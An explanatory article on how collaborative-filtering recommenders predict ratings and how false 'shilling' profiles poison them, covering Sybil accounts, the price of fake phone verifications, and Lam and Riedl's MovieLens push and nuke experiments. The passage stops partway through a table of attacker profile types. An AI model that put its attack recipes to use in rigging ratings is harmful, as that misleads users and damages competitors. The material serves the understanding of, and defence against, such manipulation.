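# How reliance on user ratings makes recommender systems vulnerable

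## How recommenders predict one person's taste from other people's ratings

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will probably like from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Shops, film and music services, and news sites all use them. Some recommenders work from descriptions of the items, such as the genre of a film or the words in an article. Many others use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from the recorded preferences of many other people. These systems need ratings from the public, and on an open service almost anybody can submit them, including people with something to sell. Resnick and Varian warned in 1997, in their introduction to a group of articles on early recommenders in *Communications of the ACM*, that owners of content might produce "mountains of positive recommendations for their own materials" and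 negative ones for their competitors.

How much damage such ratings can do depends on the arithmetic that turns ratings into predictions.

### The user–item matrix

Collaborative filtering starts from a table called a user–item matrix, which has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating wherever a user has rated an item. In this invented example, five people have rated some of five films from one to five stars.

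| | *Alien* | *Grease* | *Jaws* | *Stalker* | *Amélie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | | | 5 |
| Chloe | | 2 | 5 | | 2 |
| Dan | 2 | | 4 | | |
| Eva | | | | 5 | |

The question mark stands for the rating Ana would give *Amélie*, which the system must estimate. Thirteen of the 25 cells are empty, and real matrices are much emptier. In 2006 the DVD rental company Netflix announced a million-dollar contest to improve its recommender. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) reports that the contest data contained more than 100 million ratings, given by about 500,000 customers to more than 17,000 films. A matrix of that size has some 8.5 billion cells, so only about 1.2% of them held a rating.

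Ratings are missing mostly because nobody has time to watch 17,000 films, and people often don't rate the ones they watch. But the gaps are not random. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998) pointed out in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* that people are more likely to try, and so to rate, things they like. The ratings for *Grease*, for example, come largely from people who were willing to watch it.

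The stars in the table are explicit ratings, which are judgements that a user states, such as stars, a thumbs-up or a "helpful" vote. Many systems rely instead on implicit feedback, which is behaviour that the operator interprets as preference, such as a purchase, a click or a play. Koren and colleagues include search patterns and even mouse movements. Implicit feedback is plentiful because people produce it without trying, but it is cruder because it usually records only whether something happened. Someone who never clicked on an article may have disliked the headline or never seen it.

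### Prediction from similar users

An early automated method came from Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, a system for readers of the Usenet discussion groups. It relies on the heuristic that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. To predict Ana's rating of *Amélie*, a user-based nearest-neighbour method finds people who have rated the film and whose other ratings resemble hers. It then averages their opinions, with more weight on the people who resemble her most. For user *u* and item *i* the prediction is

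$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's mean rating, the sum runs over the neighbours *v* who have rated the item, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between the user and a neighbour. The formula uses each neighbour's deviation from that neighbour's mean because some people rate more generously than others. Four stars from someone who usually gives two is a stronger endorsement than from someone who usually gives five.

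The usual similarity is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to +1 (matching tastes):

$$w_{u,v} = \frac{\sum_j (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)(r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)^2\;\sum_j (r_{v,j}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

with *j* running over the items that both people have rated.

Only Ben and Chloe have rated *Amélie*. Ana's mean is 3, Ben's is 4 and Chloe's is 3. Ana and Ben have both rated *Alien* and *Grease*. Her deviations there are +2 and −2, and his are +1 and −2, so their similarity is (2 + 4)/√(8 × 5), or 0.95. Ana and Chloe share *Grease* and *Jaws*, with deviations of −2 and 0 for Ana and −1 and +2 for Chloe. That gives 2/√(4 × 5), or 0.45. Ben rated *Amélie* one star above his mean and Chloe rated it one star below hers. The prediction for Ana is therefore

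$$3 + \frac{0.95 \times 1 + 0.45 \times (-1)}{0.95 + 0.45} \approx 3.36$$

Ana should like the film slightly more than she likes most films. Ben's opinion outweighs Chloe's because his record looks more like Ana's.

Two shared films are too few to show that two people have similar taste. Working systems give less weight to pairs of users with few ratings in common, and they use only the closest neighbours. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, describe a version that uses the 20 closest neighbours and ignores negative correlations.

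They also describe an item-based method, which compares columns where the user-based method compares rows. It computes a similarity $s_{i,j}$ between two films from the ratings of people who have rated both, and then averages the user's own ratings of the most similar films:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j |s_{i,j}|}$$

Other people's ratings now affect Ana's recommendations only through the similarities between films. An outsider who wants to change her recommendations can invent a user and fill in a whole new row of the matrix, but can only add ratings to a film's column alongside the genuine ones already there.

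### Prediction from learned factors

Matrix factorisation drops the search for neighbours. It gives every user and every item a short list of learned numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the products:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = q_i^{T} p_u$$

The list $q_i$ gives the item's score on each factor, and $p_u$ gives how much the user likes items that score high on that factor. The system infers the factors from the ratings, so nobody chooses them in advance. One factor might separate comedies from dramas and another big action films from quiet ones, while some have no meaning that anyone can name.

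The method works only if a modest number of factors explain most of the pattern in people's taste. This is called the low-rank assumption, because the rank of a matrix is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to form its rows. Koren and colleagues give 20 to 100 factors as typical. With 50 factors, the Netflix matrix of 8.5 billion cells shrinks to about 26 million numbers, which give a prediction for every empty cell, even when no neighbour connects the person and the film.

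To find the factors, the system minimises the regularised squared error over the set *K* of known ratings:

$$\min_{q,\,p} \sum_{(u,i)\in K} \Big[ (r_{u,i} - q_i^{T} p_u)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the squared gap between a rating someone gave and the rating the model predicts. Squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones. The second term penalises large factors. Without it, the model could fit the few known ratings and their quirks almost perfectly but predict the unknown ones badly. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and designers usually choose it by testing several values on ratings kept out of training.

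Most versions also add an overall average and a bias for each user and each item, so the factors only have to account for the rest. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 below average. The estimate for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before his particular taste is taken into account.

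One common way of doing the minimisation, stochastic gradient descent, goes through the known ratings one at a time. It computes the error $e$ between the rating and the current prediction, and then shifts the item's factors by a small step γ:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e\,p_u - \lambda q_i)$$

The model updates the user's factors in the corresponding way. Because it uses the item's factors $q_i$ for everyone, a single rating by user *u* also changes the item's predicted rating for another user *v*. Ignoring the penalty, the change is $\gamma\, e\, (p_u^{T} p_v)$, which is large when the two people's factors point the same way. So a matrix-factorisation model has neighbours even though no step searches for them, and a stranger whose ratings place them close to Ana has more influence on what she sees.

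### Why designers chose this data

Collaborative filtering is attractive because it requires little information about the items. The internet radio service Pandora instead had a trained music analyst score each song on hundreds of characteristics, which is slow, expensive and specific to music. A table of ratings has the same form whether the columns are songs, films or blenders, and Koren and colleagues call collaborative filtering "domain free". They also judged it generally more accurate than methods that use descriptions of the items.

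Ratings also capture things that descriptions miss. When Resnick and colleagues designed GroupLens, Usenet readers could already filter articles by author, subject or keyword. A keyword filter can find every article about compilers, but it can't measure their quality. Human readers can judge that, as well as whether a writer is authoritative or respectful.

Relying on ratings causes the cold start problem, in which a new item has no ratings and a new user has given none. GroupLens could not make a prediction for an article that nobody had read. Similarly, the user-based method cannot use Eva's five-star rating of *Stalker* to predict Ana's taste, because the two have not rated any of the same films.

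### What makes ratings easy to corrupt

A rating expresses a person's taste, so it cannot be checked against a fact. If Dan gives *Alien* two stars, nobody can prove that this is not his real opinion, whereas anyone could check a claim about how long the film runs. Disagreeing with the majority is not evidence of lying either, because personalised systems exist to handle differences in taste, and even honest people do not reliably give the same item the same rating twice.

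The standard way of building these systems hides this difficulty. It treats recommendation as matrix completion, in which an algorithm predicts some cells of a ratings table from the others. Jannach, Resnick and colleagues (2016), in *Recommender Systems*, trace this habit to the Netflix contest. Netflix scored the entries against about 3 million ratings that it had held back and treated as correct, so an algorithm that reproduced a liar's ratings would have earned credit for it. Koren and colleagues mention users who try to tilt the ratings, and they show how to multiply each squared error by a confidence weight so that doubtful ratings count for less. But their formula takes those weights as given, so someone still has to work out which ratings to doubt.

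Resnick and colleagues thought that self-interest would keep people honest, because a user who enters false ratings gets worse predictions. That is a fair argument about a person's main account, but it doesn't apply to an account that someone opens only to enter false ratings and never uses to find things to read. GroupLens also accepted pseudonyms and, by design, gave them the same weight as real names.

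Fake accounts are cheap. Most large platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and a market exists for getting around this check. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for one fake verification over the year to July 2025: 12 cents for Amazon, 10 cents for X, and 8 cents for the cheapest platforms. Prices vary by country, from 26 cents in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where phone cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even if only 21% of numbers worked and the buyer paid for every failure, verifying a hundred Amazon accounts would cost less than $60. That does not cover a plausible rating history or, where a shop requires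 one, a purchase.

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one party controls but that appear to belong to different people. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on computer networks that have no central operator. The paper shows that one party can always pose as many in such a network, except under assumptions too extreme to hold in practice. A commercial recommender is in a better position because its operator could require everyone to prove their identity. Few operators want to do this, because each extra check also turns away honest people, whose ratings the system needs.

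In collaborative filtering, any rating, including a false one, can influence what other people see. Suppose a stranger opens a sixth account in the example, copies Ana's three ratings, and gives *Amélie* one star. The copy's similarity to Ana is 0.96, higher than Ben's, and her predicted rating falls from 3.36 to 2.60. If the copy gives the film five stars instead, the prediction rises to 3.82. An account whose ratings are chosen to change recommendations is called a false profile, or a "shilling" profile in older literature. Real attackers rarely know one person's ratings this precisely. They often know which films are popular and roughly what people think of them, and in Lam and Riedl's experiments with invented users, this knowledge was enough to move predictions by a star or more.

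Predictions that are too low also tend to be corrected less often than those that are too high. Resnick and colleagues noticed that if the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and correct the score, but if the first few rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it.

The danger is greatest for items with few ratings, which can be a large part of the catalogue when the matrix is 99% empty. The sixth account can do more to promote *Stalker* than *Amélie*. Ana had no prediction for *Stalker* because the only person who had rated it shared no film with her. If the sixth account gives it five stars, that account is her only neighbour for the film and the prediction is 4.5. A new release is vulnerable in the same way because it has hardly any ratings, and Lam and Riedl expected sellers to want to promote new releases most.

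### Mistakes, lies and campaigns

Some bad ratings are not dishonest. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey of defences (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), uses the term natural noise for accidental clicks, gifts bought for people with different tastes, and similar errors. These errors usually have no common target, so they make everybody's predictions slightly less accurate but do not combine to make one particular film a hit. A neighbour method can even use some of them. In GroupLens, if a reader misunderstood the scale and gave 1 to the best articles, their ratings would correlate negatively with those of people with similar taste, and the formula would then predict a higher score for those people when that reader gave an article a 1.

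Someone who lies from a single account, such as a novelist who gives their own book five stars, can add only one rating to the item they target. That rating has almost no effect on a book with thousands of others, but it may matter on an obscure one. A person who controls many fake accounts, called Sybil accounts, can add as many ratings as they are willing to pay for. These accounts also leave traces, because the same person or program usually creates them all and fills in their ratings.

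Organised real users are harder to deal with. Lam and Riedl mention eBay members who bought good feedback from other members. The accounts in such a scheme belong to real people with real histories and would pass any identity check. It may not even be clear that anyone is lying. If members of a fan club agree to give a band's new album five stars on the day it comes out, they may sincerely believe it deserves them, but the album's standing will still reflect the club's organisation as much as its members' taste.

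A push attack tries to raise an item's standing so that the system recommends it to more people, and a nuke attack tries to lower it. A third kind has no target item and aims to make the recommendations worse in general, so that people stop trusting the service and perhaps move to a competitor. All three are forms of data poisoning, which means changing what a model learns by adding to or altering the data it learns from. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues wrote in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005) that recommenders are unusual among information systems because they are meant to let unknown users change the system's behaviour, which in most systems would count as an intrusion. A recommender's operator can therefore object only to the ratings that are biased, and has to find them first.

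Whether a push or a nuke has worked depends on what people see. Most services show each user only a top-N list, the *N* items with the highest predicted ratings for that user. Raising a film's predicted rating from two stars to three will usually leave it off the list, while raising it from four to five may put it at the top. Getting a film off the list is easier, because its predicted rating only has to fall far enough for another item to replace it.

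## Honest ratings measured twice

The prediction for Ana treated her five stars for *Alien* as a fixed fact about her. She might give the film four stars if the site asked her again next year, or if it had just displayed a four beside the title. Both possibilities matter to anyone defending a recommender, because they have to identify false ratings by comparing them with honest ones.

### The same film, rated again

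The GroupLens lab at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, and uses it for research. From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens homepage showed members the title of a film and asked whether they had seen it. Those who had could rate it immediately, even if they had rated it before. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 1,444 cases in which a member rated a film again at least 30 days after the first rating. The median gap was three years.

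When members rated films again, they gave exactly the same rating 49% of the time, on a scale from half a star to five stars in half-star steps. The old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so people who liked a film the first time mostly still liked it. The two sets of ratings put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time.

Some of these changes must reflect real changes of opinion, since three years is long enough to stop liking a film. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), which Chen and colleagues cite, also found that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions. MovieLens members are enthusiasts who rate many films, and casual raters may well be less consistent.

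### The magic barrier

If Ana would pick a different number next week, no algorithm can reliably predict the one she picks tonight. Researchers call the resulting limit on accuracy the magic barrier. Said, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Users and Noise*, described it mathematically and estimated it for a commercial film recommender. The usual definition, which *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) sets out, is the square root of the average variance of repeated ratings:

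$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(u,i)\in X}\sigma_{u,i}^2}$$

Here *X* is a set of user–item pairs, and $\sigma_{u,i}^2$ is the variance of the ratings that user *u* gives item *i* on different occasions. Suppose Ana rates three films on four evenings each:

| | Her four ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| *Grease* | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| *Jaws* | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

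The average variance is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.5 stars. Even the best possible recommender, which would predict her three means exactly every time, would have a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings) of half a star. An algorithm with a smaller error on these twelve ratings has fitted its predictions to Ana's moods, and it will probably do worse on the next twelve.

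The repeat ratings from MovieLens allow a rough estimate for real people. The rating changed in 51% of cases, each time by at least half a star, so the average squared change was at least 0.51 × 0.25, or about 0.13. If all of that was noise and both ratings were equally noisy, each contributed half, which puts the barrier at a quarter of a star or more. Changes larger than half a star would raise the estimate, and lasting changes of taste would lower it.

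The limit also differs from person to person. Said and Bellogín (2018) found that recommenders make smaller errors for users whose ratings are more coherent. Measuring accuracy precisely against such unstable ratings is close to impossible, because every user would have to rate the same item an estimated 1,000 times or more (*Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining*, 2017).

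But a recommender's errors are not all noise. In the same prompt, MovieLens also asked members who had not seen a film to guess how they would rate it, and 551 of those guesses preceded a real rating by at least a day. Chen and colleagues combined the forecasts of several recommenders with other data about the films and members, and explained 34% of the variation in the later ratings. Adding the member's own guess raised that to 51% and cut the average squared error by 26%. People can't predict what mood they will be in when they watch a film, so the improvement probably came mostly from things that members knew about their own taste but had never expressed in a rating.

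### Films that people never rate

People mostly rate films they expect to like, so the gaps in the matrix are "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a rating is absent depends on what it would have been. The guesses give a rare measurement of this effect. Members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had guessed at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one.

Suppose that 1,000 people would give a film five stars, another 1,000 would give it one, and all of them guess correctly. At those rates, the film collects 102 five-star ratings and six one-star ratings. Its average rating is 4.8 stars, although the average would be 3 if all 2,000 people rated it.

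This selection probably hides a push attack better than a nuke attack. A few false five-star ratings look normal beside 102 genuine ones, and most of the people who would disagree never watch the film. Six false one-star ratings would be easier to spot because they would double the number of bad ratings, though they would lower the average only to 4.6.

### How much cover this gives a liar

False ratings are easy to hide because honest ratings are hard to predict. Even with all its information, Chen and colleagues' combined model left about two-thirds of the variation in honest ratings unexplained, and its predictions were off by 0.72 stars on average. So a five-star rating from someone predicted to give four is no reason for suspicion.

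Inconsistency seems to provide less of this cover than ordinary disagreement does. If a person's first and second ratings are equally noisy, a correlation of 0.86 implies that about 14% of the variation is instability and the rest comes from lasting differences between films and between people. The comparison is rough because the 14% and the two-thirds come from different sets of ratings, but it suggests that a liar benefits mainly because honest people have tastes no algorithm has learned.

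Asking people to confirm their ratings would not help much, because a program that controls fake accounts can store each rating and repeat it exactly, which honest members did only half the time. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) describes techniques that look for noisy ratings from honest people and then remove or correct them. Someone who lies consistently could pass such a filter more easily than an honest person who changes their mind.

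Noise does much less to hide a large campaign, because the false ratings all push the average the same way. If a film has 100 honest ratings with an average of three stars and a standard deviation of one star, chance alone typically shifts the average by about 0.1 stars. Five false five-star ratings also raise it by about 0.1, so nobody could detect them from the average. Fifty would raise it by 0.67. To recognize even that shift, the operator has to know the honest average, but the false ratings are mixed in with the data that would show it. Statistical detectors therefore look for other differences between false ratings and noisy honest ones.

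### When sincere ratings follow a false prediction

False ratings might also change the honest ones. People see the system's prediction before they rate a film, and their ratings are then used in later predictions. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested part of this loop by altering the predictions that MovieLens users saw.

Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes the experiments. In the first, users re-rated films while seeing predictions that sometimes differed from their own earlier ratings. They were generally consistent, but they tended to move towards the altered predictions, and some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In the second, users rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had skewed up or down, while a control group saw accurate ones. Users tended to rate towards the prediction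 whether or not it was skewed.

Users noticed the poor predictions, at least in that they were less satisfied with the system. Joseph Konstan, a leader of the research group, thought this loss of trust would do more harm than the false ratings. Losing users' trust would also suit an attacker who wants to drive people away from a competitor's service.

The researchers concluded that recommenders would take longer than expected to recover from false ratings. The hope had been that people who watched a bad film on a false recommendation would come back and rate it accurately. A simple model shows why the pull of the displayed number slows this down. Suppose a system displays a film's plain average, and false ratings have raised that average by *d* stars. Each honest viewer then rates the film too high by α*d*, where α is the fraction of the error that the viewer adopts. If the film already has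 *n* ratings, one more honest rating changes the error to

$$d' = d \times \frac{n+\alpha}{n+1}$$

When α is zero, a film with 100 ratings needs another 100 honest ones to halve the error. It needs about 140 if α is 0.2, and about 300 if α is 0.5. These values of α are invented, but in this model the error keeps shrinking for any α below one, though more slowly when the pull is stronger.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a much larger experiment on how early votes affect online comments, working with a news site they could not name. Over five months, in a sample of 101,281 comments, they randomly added an up-vote to some and a down-vote to others. They randomised because a comment with a high score might simply be a good comment. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than if the researchers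 had left it alone, and its final score was 25% higher on average.

The false down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two roughly cancelled out. People did not correct the false up-votes. *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the paper's finding that comments given a false up-vote received down-votes about as often as comments in the control group.

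The researchers concluded that changes of opinion explained at least part of the effect, Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. They found little evidence that a false up-vote merely attracts people who were going to vote up anyway. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers could not detect it in economics, IT, general news or "fun", so it is risky to assume the same 25% for films or blenders.

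On Reddit, false down-votes did last. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, randomly up-voted about a third of each and down-voted another third, and checked the scores four days later. After subtracting their own votes, they found that an up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an up-vote had no clear effect on the average score, but a down-vote cut it by 37%. A few very popular items dominate these averages, but both up-votes and down-votes also affected posts' scores in rank-based tests, which such items barely influence.

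The way the sites order comments may explain the difference. The site in the earlier experiment did not sort comments by popularity. Reddit does, and by default it shows only the top 200. Glenski and Weninger therefore suspect that one down-vote in a long thread can hide a comment from people who might have corrected its score. A recommender is more like Reddit, because a film with a low predicted rating drops off the top-N list.

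Predictions may also affect who watches a film. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) cites a field experiment on the site in which recommendations changed what members expected of films, and those expectations predicted what they watched. That would help explain why scores that are too low get corrected less often than scores that are too high, as Resnick and colleagues noticed.

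Ordinary use of MovieLens suggests that there are limits to how much a displayed prediction influences ratings. The site shows its predictions beside films, yet in the 551 cases where a member guessed how they would rate a film and later rated it, the ratings averaged half a star below the site's prediction and correlated with it at only 0.34. These figures don't measure the prediction's influence, because some members may not have seen it and the ratings might have been even lower without it.

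None of these experiments followed the whole loop, in which false profiles change a prediction, the prediction changes honest ratings, and those ratings go back into the model. Cosley and colleagues altered the displayed predictions directly, and the two vote experiments used public scores that were the same for everyone. It is also unclear whether people's beliefs changed or only their answers. Someone who enters a four beside a displayed four may like the film more, or may have had no firm opinion and taken the number as a hint. The system stores a four in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again months later, with no prediction on the screen.

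## The 2004 MovieLens experiment with invented users

Cosley and colleagues changed MovieLens predictions directly, but an outsider would have to do it by entering ratings. In 2004 Lam and Riedl, from the same laboratory, measured how well that works by adding invented users to a set of MovieLens ratings and recalculating the predictions. They had reason to wonder whether this was already happening, because Sony Pictures had admitted in 2001 to promoting new films with quotes from critics who did not exist, and one long-term MovieLens member was convinced that people were promoting new releases there with false ratings. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this in the real data and found none.

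*Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011) dates research on such attacks to 2002, when O'Mahony and two colleagues in Dublin published an attack on collaborative filtering. *An Evaluation of Neighbourhood Formation on the Performance of Collaborative Filtering* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2004) defines a system's robustness as its ability to give consistent predictions. *Collaborative Recommendation*, by the same three authors and from the same year, divides robustness into accuracy, which concerns the whole system, and stability, which concerns how far an attack moves the predictions for its target.

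The Dublin group made its false profiles by copying real users' ratings and adding a false rating of the target. These profiles showed that the user-based method could be manipulated, but few outsiders can read other people's complete ratings. Lam and Riedl gave their attacker only public statistics. They also attacked the item-based method and checked whether the target films reached the recommendation lists people see.

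### Building the invented users

The data set had 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale of one to five stars. Lam and Riedl chose 22 target films that ranged from a future release with no ratings to a popular film with 2,654. They added 25, 50 or 100 invented users, who gave every target five stars in a push attack and one star in a nuke attack.

An account that rates only the target film has no effect on a neighbour-based system, as the textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* point out, so the invented users had to rate other films too. Lam and Riedl generated these ratings in two ways. For a random profile, they drew each rating from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matches MovieLens ratings as a whole. For an average profile, they used a curve of the same width centred on each film's own average, so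 the profile tended to rate well-liked films highly and disliked films poorly. MovieLens displayed those averages publicly.

Both kinds of profile rated every film in the catalogue, because the user-based system discounted neighbours who had rated few of the same films as a user. If two people had both rated *n* films and *n* was below 50, the system multiplied their similarity by *n*/50. An account that had rated only five of the same films as Ana would have its similarity to her cut to a tenth.

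Lam and Riedl ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two prediction methods, two kinds of profile, two attack goals (push or nuke), and three attack sizes.

### One prediction under attack

A small invented case shows how a push attack works on the user-based method. A user's mean rating is 3, and two honest neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5, rated a film one star below their own means. The prediction is

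$$3 + \frac{0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (-1)}{0.5 + 0.5} = 2.0$$

Three false users now give the film five stars. Their ratings average 3.6, so each contributes a deviation of +1.4, and each has a similarity of 0.8 to the user. The prediction becomes

$$3 + \frac{-1 + 3 \times 0.8 \times 1.4}{1 + 3 \times 0.8} = 3 + \frac{2.36}{3.4} \approx 3.7$$

The honest neighbours' ratings have not changed, but they now carry less than a third of the total weight. If the system used only the three closest neighbours, it would exclude the honest ones and predict 4.4.

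Lam and Riedl's system consulted 20 neighbours. A colleague suggested that so few made it easy for false users to crowd out honest ones, so they repeated some of the experiments with 500. The results barely changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate. One likely reason is that only people who have rated a film can be neighbours for it. Half of the 22 targets had fewer than 100 ratings, so for those films a hundred invented users outnumbered the real users who could be consulted, whatever the size of the neighbourhood.

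Average profiles make better false neighbours because most people's tastes partly follow the consensus. Someone who rates acclaimed films above their own mean and poor ones below it will correlate with a profile that does the same. A random profile can correlate with a user only by chance. The typical user in this data had rated about 134 films. Over that many films, the correlation between a person's ratings and random numbers averages zero but typically differs from zero by about 1/√134, or 0.09. The system accepted neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.1, so roughly one random profile in eight would qualify.

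### What happened to the predictions

Lam and Riedl's main measure of the damage to predictions was prediction shift, the average change in an item's predicted rating caused by an attack. If $p_{u,i}$ is the prediction for user *u* and target *i* before the attack and $p'_{u,i}$ is the prediction afterwards, then

$$\text{prediction shift} = \frac{1}{|U|\,|T|}\sum_{u\in U}\sum_{i\in T}\left(p'_{u,i}-p_{u,i}\right)$$

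where *U* is the set of users and *T* is the set of targets. The push attacks with the fewest and the most invented users had these effects:

| Method | Profile | Invented users | Prediction shift (stars) | Change in top-40 appearances | Rise in mean absolute error (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 25 | 0.50 | +711% | 0.002 |
| User-based | Random | 100 | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
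| User-based | Average | 25 | 1.03 | +1,286% | 0.006 |
| User-based | Average | 100 | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| Item-based | Random | 25 | 0.03 | +150% | 0.002 |
| Item-based | Random | 100 | 0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average | 25 | 0.36 | +158% | 0.002 |
| Item-based | Average | 100 | 0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |

Against the user-based method, 25 invented profiles based on each film's average rating moved predictions further than 100 random profiles. The largest attack raised predictions by 1.30 stars, and 48% of the predictions for target films reached five stars.

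The same attack moved item-based predictions by 0.47 stars, and only about 0.1% of them reached five stars. The item-based formula averages the user's own ratings of similar films, so no outsider can push Ana's prediction above the highest rating she gave to any of those films.

Nuke attacks with 100 average profiles lowered predictions by 0.96 stars under the user-based method and 0.36 under the item-based one. They cut the targets' appearances in top-40 lists by 75% and 71%, respectively.

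### Places on the list

To measure what an attack does to the lists that people see, Lam and Riedl introduced expected top-N occupancy, which is the number of target items that an average user can expect to find in their top-N list:

$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\sum_{i\in T} P(i \text{ is in the top } N \text{ for } u)$$

The formula includes a probability because predictions often tie. Suppose one target film is second on someone's top-5 list, and another ties with two other films for the last two places. The first film counts as 1. The second gets a place in two-thirds of random orderings, so it counts as 0.67, and the occupancy for that user is 1.67. Lam and Riedl checked 137,991 searches for recommendations on MovieLens and set *N* to 40 because the median search ended within the first 40 films.

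Before the attack, the average user-based list contained 0.57 of the 22 films the attacker had targeted. Adding 100 average profiles raised this by 1,918%, to about 11.5, which was more than a quarter of the list. In the average item-based list, the same attack raised the number of targeted films from 0.24 to about 0.5, a 117% increase that looks large only because the starting figure was so small.

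The two measures can also give conflicting results. Against the item-based method, 100 random profiles shifted predictions by only 0.07 stars but more than tripled the targets' appearances, while average profiles shifted predictions nearly seven times as much but had a smaller effect on the lists. More strangely, random profiles meant to nuke the targets made them appear over four times as often.

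Lam and Riedl could not fully explain the failed nuke, but in small examples they saw that an attack on the item-based method could raise a film's predicted rating for some users and lower it for others. That would account for much of the disagreement. Suppose four people have a predicted rating of 3.9 for a film, and it needs 4.3 to make their lists. If an attack raises two of the predictions to 4.4 and lowers the other two to 3.4, the prediction shift is zero, but the film is now on two lists. The lower predictions don't remove it from any list, because it wasn't on any before the attack. Before the item-based attacks, the 22 targets together filled an average of 0.24 places per list, so any given target was missing from almost every list. Even random changes to the predictions would therefore tend to put more targets on lists.

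Later researchers often used a simpler measure, the hit ratio, which is the share of users whose top-N list contains the pushed item. When only one item is pushed and there are no ties, the hit ratio equals expected occupancy.

### Why the operator might not notice

Operators usually judge a recommender by its mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. This error never rose by more than 0.023 stars in these 24 experiments. The attack that filled more than a quarter of the average list with its targets raised the error by 0.019 stars. MovieLens displayed predictions in half-star steps, so few members would have noticed a change that small.

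The average error barely changes because the 22 target films had only 10,010 of the 999,799 ratings, or 1%. If an attack made the predictions for all 10,010 worse by 1.3 stars, the average error would rise by 0.013 stars.

Lam and Riedl had expected to show that the usual measures could not reveal an attack, but they concluded that they had too little evidence either way. Researchers who compare algorithms often treat differences of about this size as significant, so an operator who saw a sudden change might investigate. The operator would still have to distinguish an attack from other causes, and could not tell from the average which films to check.

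Films with few ratings gained the most places on user-based lists. In the attack with 100 average profiles, a film's number of ratings accounted for 87% of the variation in how many appearances it gained. How much people disagreed about a film made no measurable difference, although Lam and Riedl had expected controversial films to be easier to move. They suggested that operators protect new films with initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

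A service might protect privacy by keeping only a few ratings from each user, but Lam and Riedl warn in *Privacy, Shilling, and The Value of Information in Recommender Systems* that every item might then have few enough ratings to be an easy target. However, an attacker would also need to know more about which ratings the system keeps, so attacks might not become easier overall.

### What an attacker has to know

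Researchers at DePaul University in Chicago extended this work by looking for profiles that needed less information or worked against the item-based method. The main types differ in the ratings they add to the one for the target:

| Profile | Other ratings in a push attack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | A real user's ratings | Individual users' complete ratings |
| Random | Random values around the overall average | The overall average and spread |
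| Average | Values near each item's own average | The average for every item the profile rates |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few very popular items, random values for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for a few favourites of one audience, usually the lowest mark for others | What that audience likes |

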